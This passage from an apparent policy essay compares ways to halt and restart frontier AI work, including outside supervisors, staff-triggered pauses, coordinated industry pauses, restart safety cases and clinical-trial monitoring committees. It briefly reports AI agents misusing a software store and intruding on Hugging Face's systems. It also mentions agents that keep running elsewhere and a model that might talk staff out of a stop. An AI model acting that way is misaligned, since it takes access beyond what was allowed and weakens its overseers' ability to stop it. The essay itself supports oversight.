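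The team could impose a short emergency stop that only the independent body could extend, and the company would have a right to a fast appeal. The company's contract would require it to record and publish every override, with a name and a reason. The supervisors would also have to record their decisions not to act. This last requirement addresses a failure that Rosenbacke and colleagues describe in banking, where the Swiss financial regulator voiced concerns about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023.

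A company that signed alone would have to follow stops that its rivals could ignore, so the stops on training and release would take effect only after a set number of companies had signed. Until then, Rosenbacke and colleagues ask companies only to publish who holds each power and what they have decided. They acknowledge that a company could still leave the contract or move its work abroad, and that lasting supervision would need legislation.

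The independent body is the weakest part of the design. It would be at the top of the escalation path and decide whether to extend an emergency stop. But under the suggested terms, it would have five to seven members who read companies' answers about who holds control, do not evaluate models and cannot stop anything. It could judge whether a company had followed its procedures, but it would need its own technical staff and different powers to judge whether a model was too dangerous to restart.

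A junior engineer may notice trouble before any supervisor does. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) imagines that the US government has taken over the development of AI that matches people in every intellectual field. She proposes that any member of the technical staff be able to halt a training run immediately. The request would go to one senior colleague, who would carry it out. Senior staff would take turns in this role and have no contact with the model while they held it, so that it could not talk them out of stopping the run.

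Longer pauses would need approval from more senior people. The staff member might have to justify the halt to the compliance and risk teams within an hour. If those teams found the threat credible, the case would go to the project's board and a senior government official within several more hours. The board would have the final say. The president could also order a halt through the same senior colleague.

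Suppose that 200 people hold this power and each has a 1% chance of raising a false alarm in a given month. There would be an average of two false alarms a month, and an 87% chance of at least one. But if five people notice a real danger and each has an even chance of acting, there is a 97% chance that somebody stops the run. False alarms are a minor drawback if each pauses the run for an hour, but they would be a serious problem if each pause lasted a week, which is a good reason to require approval for longer pauses.

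Hastings-Woodhouse recognises that someone could use a pause as sabotage. She mentions an alternative in which staff request a pause and the compliance or risk team reviews the request quickly, but the review might come too late. Her version, which lets staff pause directly, is better for training runs because training can continue from a saved copy after a false alarm.

A halt at one company does nothing about a similar model elsewhere. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 proposal, set out five steps for dealing with this:

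1. Evaluators test the most advanced models for dangerous abilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and on similar models, including releases and related publications.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and also pause similar work.
4. The developer isolates the model, investigates and adds safeguards.
5. Developers resume only when they reach a set safety threshold.

They describe four versions, ranging from public pressure to a legal requirement, and find a shared auditor particularly promising. Each company would let the same auditor test its models and tell the other companies if a model failed. Companies would be wary of giving one auditor so much power, and a company could break any private contract and pay the penalty. An agreement directly between competitors might also break antitrust law. If companies used different auditors, a company that had fallen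 behind might try to trigger a pause to catch up.

False alarms also do more harm when they stop every developer. If five developers each test one safe model, and each test has a 5% false alarm rate, the chance of a needless industry-wide pause is 23%. With the one-way override's 14.5% rate, the chance is 54%. This supports Alaga and Schuett's view that the danger threshold for a coordinated pause should be very high. A company could use a lower threshold for halting its own work.

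| Arrangement | Who can cause a halt | Who permits a restart |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | The company | The company |
| Outside supervisor | The supervisor, for listed actions | Not specified; an emergency stop lapses unless the independent body extends it |
| Staff-triggered pause | Any technical staff member, or the president | The board, if staff cannot resolve the concern |
| Coordinated pause, voluntary | Each developer, under public pressure | Each developer |
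| Coordinated pause, by agreement | A developer whose model fails, by notifying the others | The developers together |
| Coordinated pause, shared auditor | The auditor, by reporting a failure | The auditor |
| Coordinated pause, required by law | The regulator, after a failure | The regulator, on the auditor's advice |

### What a restart should require

Without restart conditions, cautious people have no clear point at which they can agree to continue. They may keep a safe system idle for weeks because nobody wants to be responsible for the next accident. People who want to continue can also exploit the lack of conditions by restarting jobs one at a time without ever announcing that the halt is over, and no one can object that they have broken a condition.

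Before restarting, the developer should have to show what caused the stop, what it has changed, and that the change works. When OpenAI restarted its experiments after the July outage, it had replaced the overloaded software store but had not dealt with the agents' behaviour, and the agents were soon misusing the new store. A restart condition about their behaviour would have made the problem harder to overlook.

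Alaga and Schuett suggest that the standard for restarting could be higher than the standard for avoiding a pause, for example by requiring harder and more varied tests. The earlier figures support this. Among 1,000 systems, the rule stops 70 dangerous ones and 45 safe ones, so a stopped system has a 61% chance of being dangerous. If it then passes the same test on new tasks, the chance is still 33%, compared with 3.4% for a system that passed the first time. The stopped system would need four independent passes in a row to bring its chance of being dangerous down to that level. This assumes that the developer has changed nothing. A good repair would reduce the number of passes needed, but someone would have to show that the repair worked.

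Hastings-Woodhouse would require the technical team to present a safety case to the board before resuming. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. The team would also need one at checkpoints before and after pretraining, before internal use, and before the model received access to more systems. A supermajority of the board would have to approve each step.

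Under her rules, extending a pause requires increasingly senior approval, but resuming training requires a safety case. It is unclear what happens if nobody approves the extension and nobody has made the case. The answer could depend on how far the concern has been escalated. An hour-long pause could lapse if the compliance and risk teams reject the concern in writing. Once a concern reaches the board, the run should stay stopped until the board accepts a safety case.

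Hastings-Woodhouse also acknowledges that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's, and concludes that pauses are likely to be necessary. A developer would reasonably object to a condition it cannot meet, so it could be allowed to restart in stages, each requiring a narrower safety case. Showing that a model is safe to run without internet access is much easier than showing it is safe to release.

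Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that each company, before it is under pressure, publish what it must complete before its next major step. These requirements could include particular evaluations, a review of serious incidents, and a decision on each remaining uncertainty. The supervisor would verify that the company had met them and publish any override. The company would also publish how long each generation of its models took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. A growing gap between the two would be a warning that the company was carrying unresolved problems into the next model, though a long review can still be done badly.

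These rules put the burden of proof on the developer, which has the evidence and profits from restarting. The reviewer should not belong to the team whose run stopped, and should have a deadline for replying, since an overloaded reviewer could otherwise cause the needless delay that the conditions are meant to prevent. If the reviewer misses the deadline, the case should go to someone more senior, because an automatic restart would reward a developer for sending its evidence late.

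### Where the clinical model fits worst

Monitoring committees usually meet every few months, but AI agents can do serious damage in minutes. The best response is to divide the work by speed. An automatic control can stop a job within seconds, staff on call can extend the stop within the hour, and the committee can take several days to decide on the restart. Stock exchanges similarly halt trading when a sharp fall in prices reaches a level they set in advance.

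Slow review is also useful. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. A committee that met monthly and looked for patterns might have recognised its significance earlier.

Dividing the work between a fixed boundary and a committee doesn't help with a danger that no automatic control recognises and that develops faster than people can respond. Hastings-Woodhouse mentions the speculative possibility that a system could improve itself beyond anyone's control within hours or minutes. A committee is useful in that case only if it has to give permission before the run starts. The rules can also become outdated. Amodei, in an essay also called *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to a talking tree that needs a day to say hello. He notes that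 in four years AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

A second difficulty is that a trial's committee watches over participants who agreed to take part, but Hugging Face never agreed to take part in OpenAI's evaluation. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing its source, and Perez reports that OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. A committee that sees only the developer's data may learn of harm elsewhere only after others have.

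Outsiders need a way to reach the committee directly, and a credible report from one of them should be enough to trigger a temporary stop. Stopping the original system may not end the harm, because agents can keep running on other companies' computers. Perez proposes a legal duty to maintain the ability to stop an agent wherever someone could halt it, along with emergency powers over the underlying infrastructure. No monitoring committee has comparable powers, so stopping these agents requires law as well as better committees.

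Some losses are also permanent. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, cannot get them back. In the arrhythmia trial, the monitoring board learned that the drugs were dangerous by counting deaths. Those deaths were terrible, but the number of patients at risk was limited and the evidence protected many others. This method does not work for a possible catastrophe, because it would require waiting for several to occur.

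A project can keep its early steps small and require the committee's approval before the large ones. The CAIRO6 trial confined its first 80 patients to nine specialist centres and planned to add about fifteen hospitals only if the first stage went well. An AI developer can likewise test a model in isolation, then with a few users, and ask the committee for permission before each expansion.

It can also make permission harder to get when a step is irreversible. In the earlier example of a five-member committee whose members each have a 20% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model, a simple majority clears it 6% of the time. Requiring four votes lowers that to 0.7%. But if each member also has a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting a safe model, requiring four votes raises the share of safe models blocked from 6% to 26%. Blocking that many safe models is reasonable when the decision can't be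 reversed, but not for a routine test.

The last objection is that monitoring committees only advise, so they are an odd precedent for giving anyone the power to halt. Their advice carries weight because a sponsor that ignores a warning usually has to explain itself to a regulator whose approval it needs to sell the drug, and because ethics boards can act on their own. An AI company that ignores its advisers may face neither check, and without them an advisory committee copied from medicine would be much weaker than the original.

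An AI developer could make up for this by giving its committee the power to impose a short, reversible stop and requiring outside consent to lift it early. A developer that won't accept that could at least let the committee publish its advice or send it directly to a regulator. In Sweden, senior judges similarly give a public opinion on proposed laws before parliament votes. They can't block a law, but the public can see their objections if the government goes ahead.
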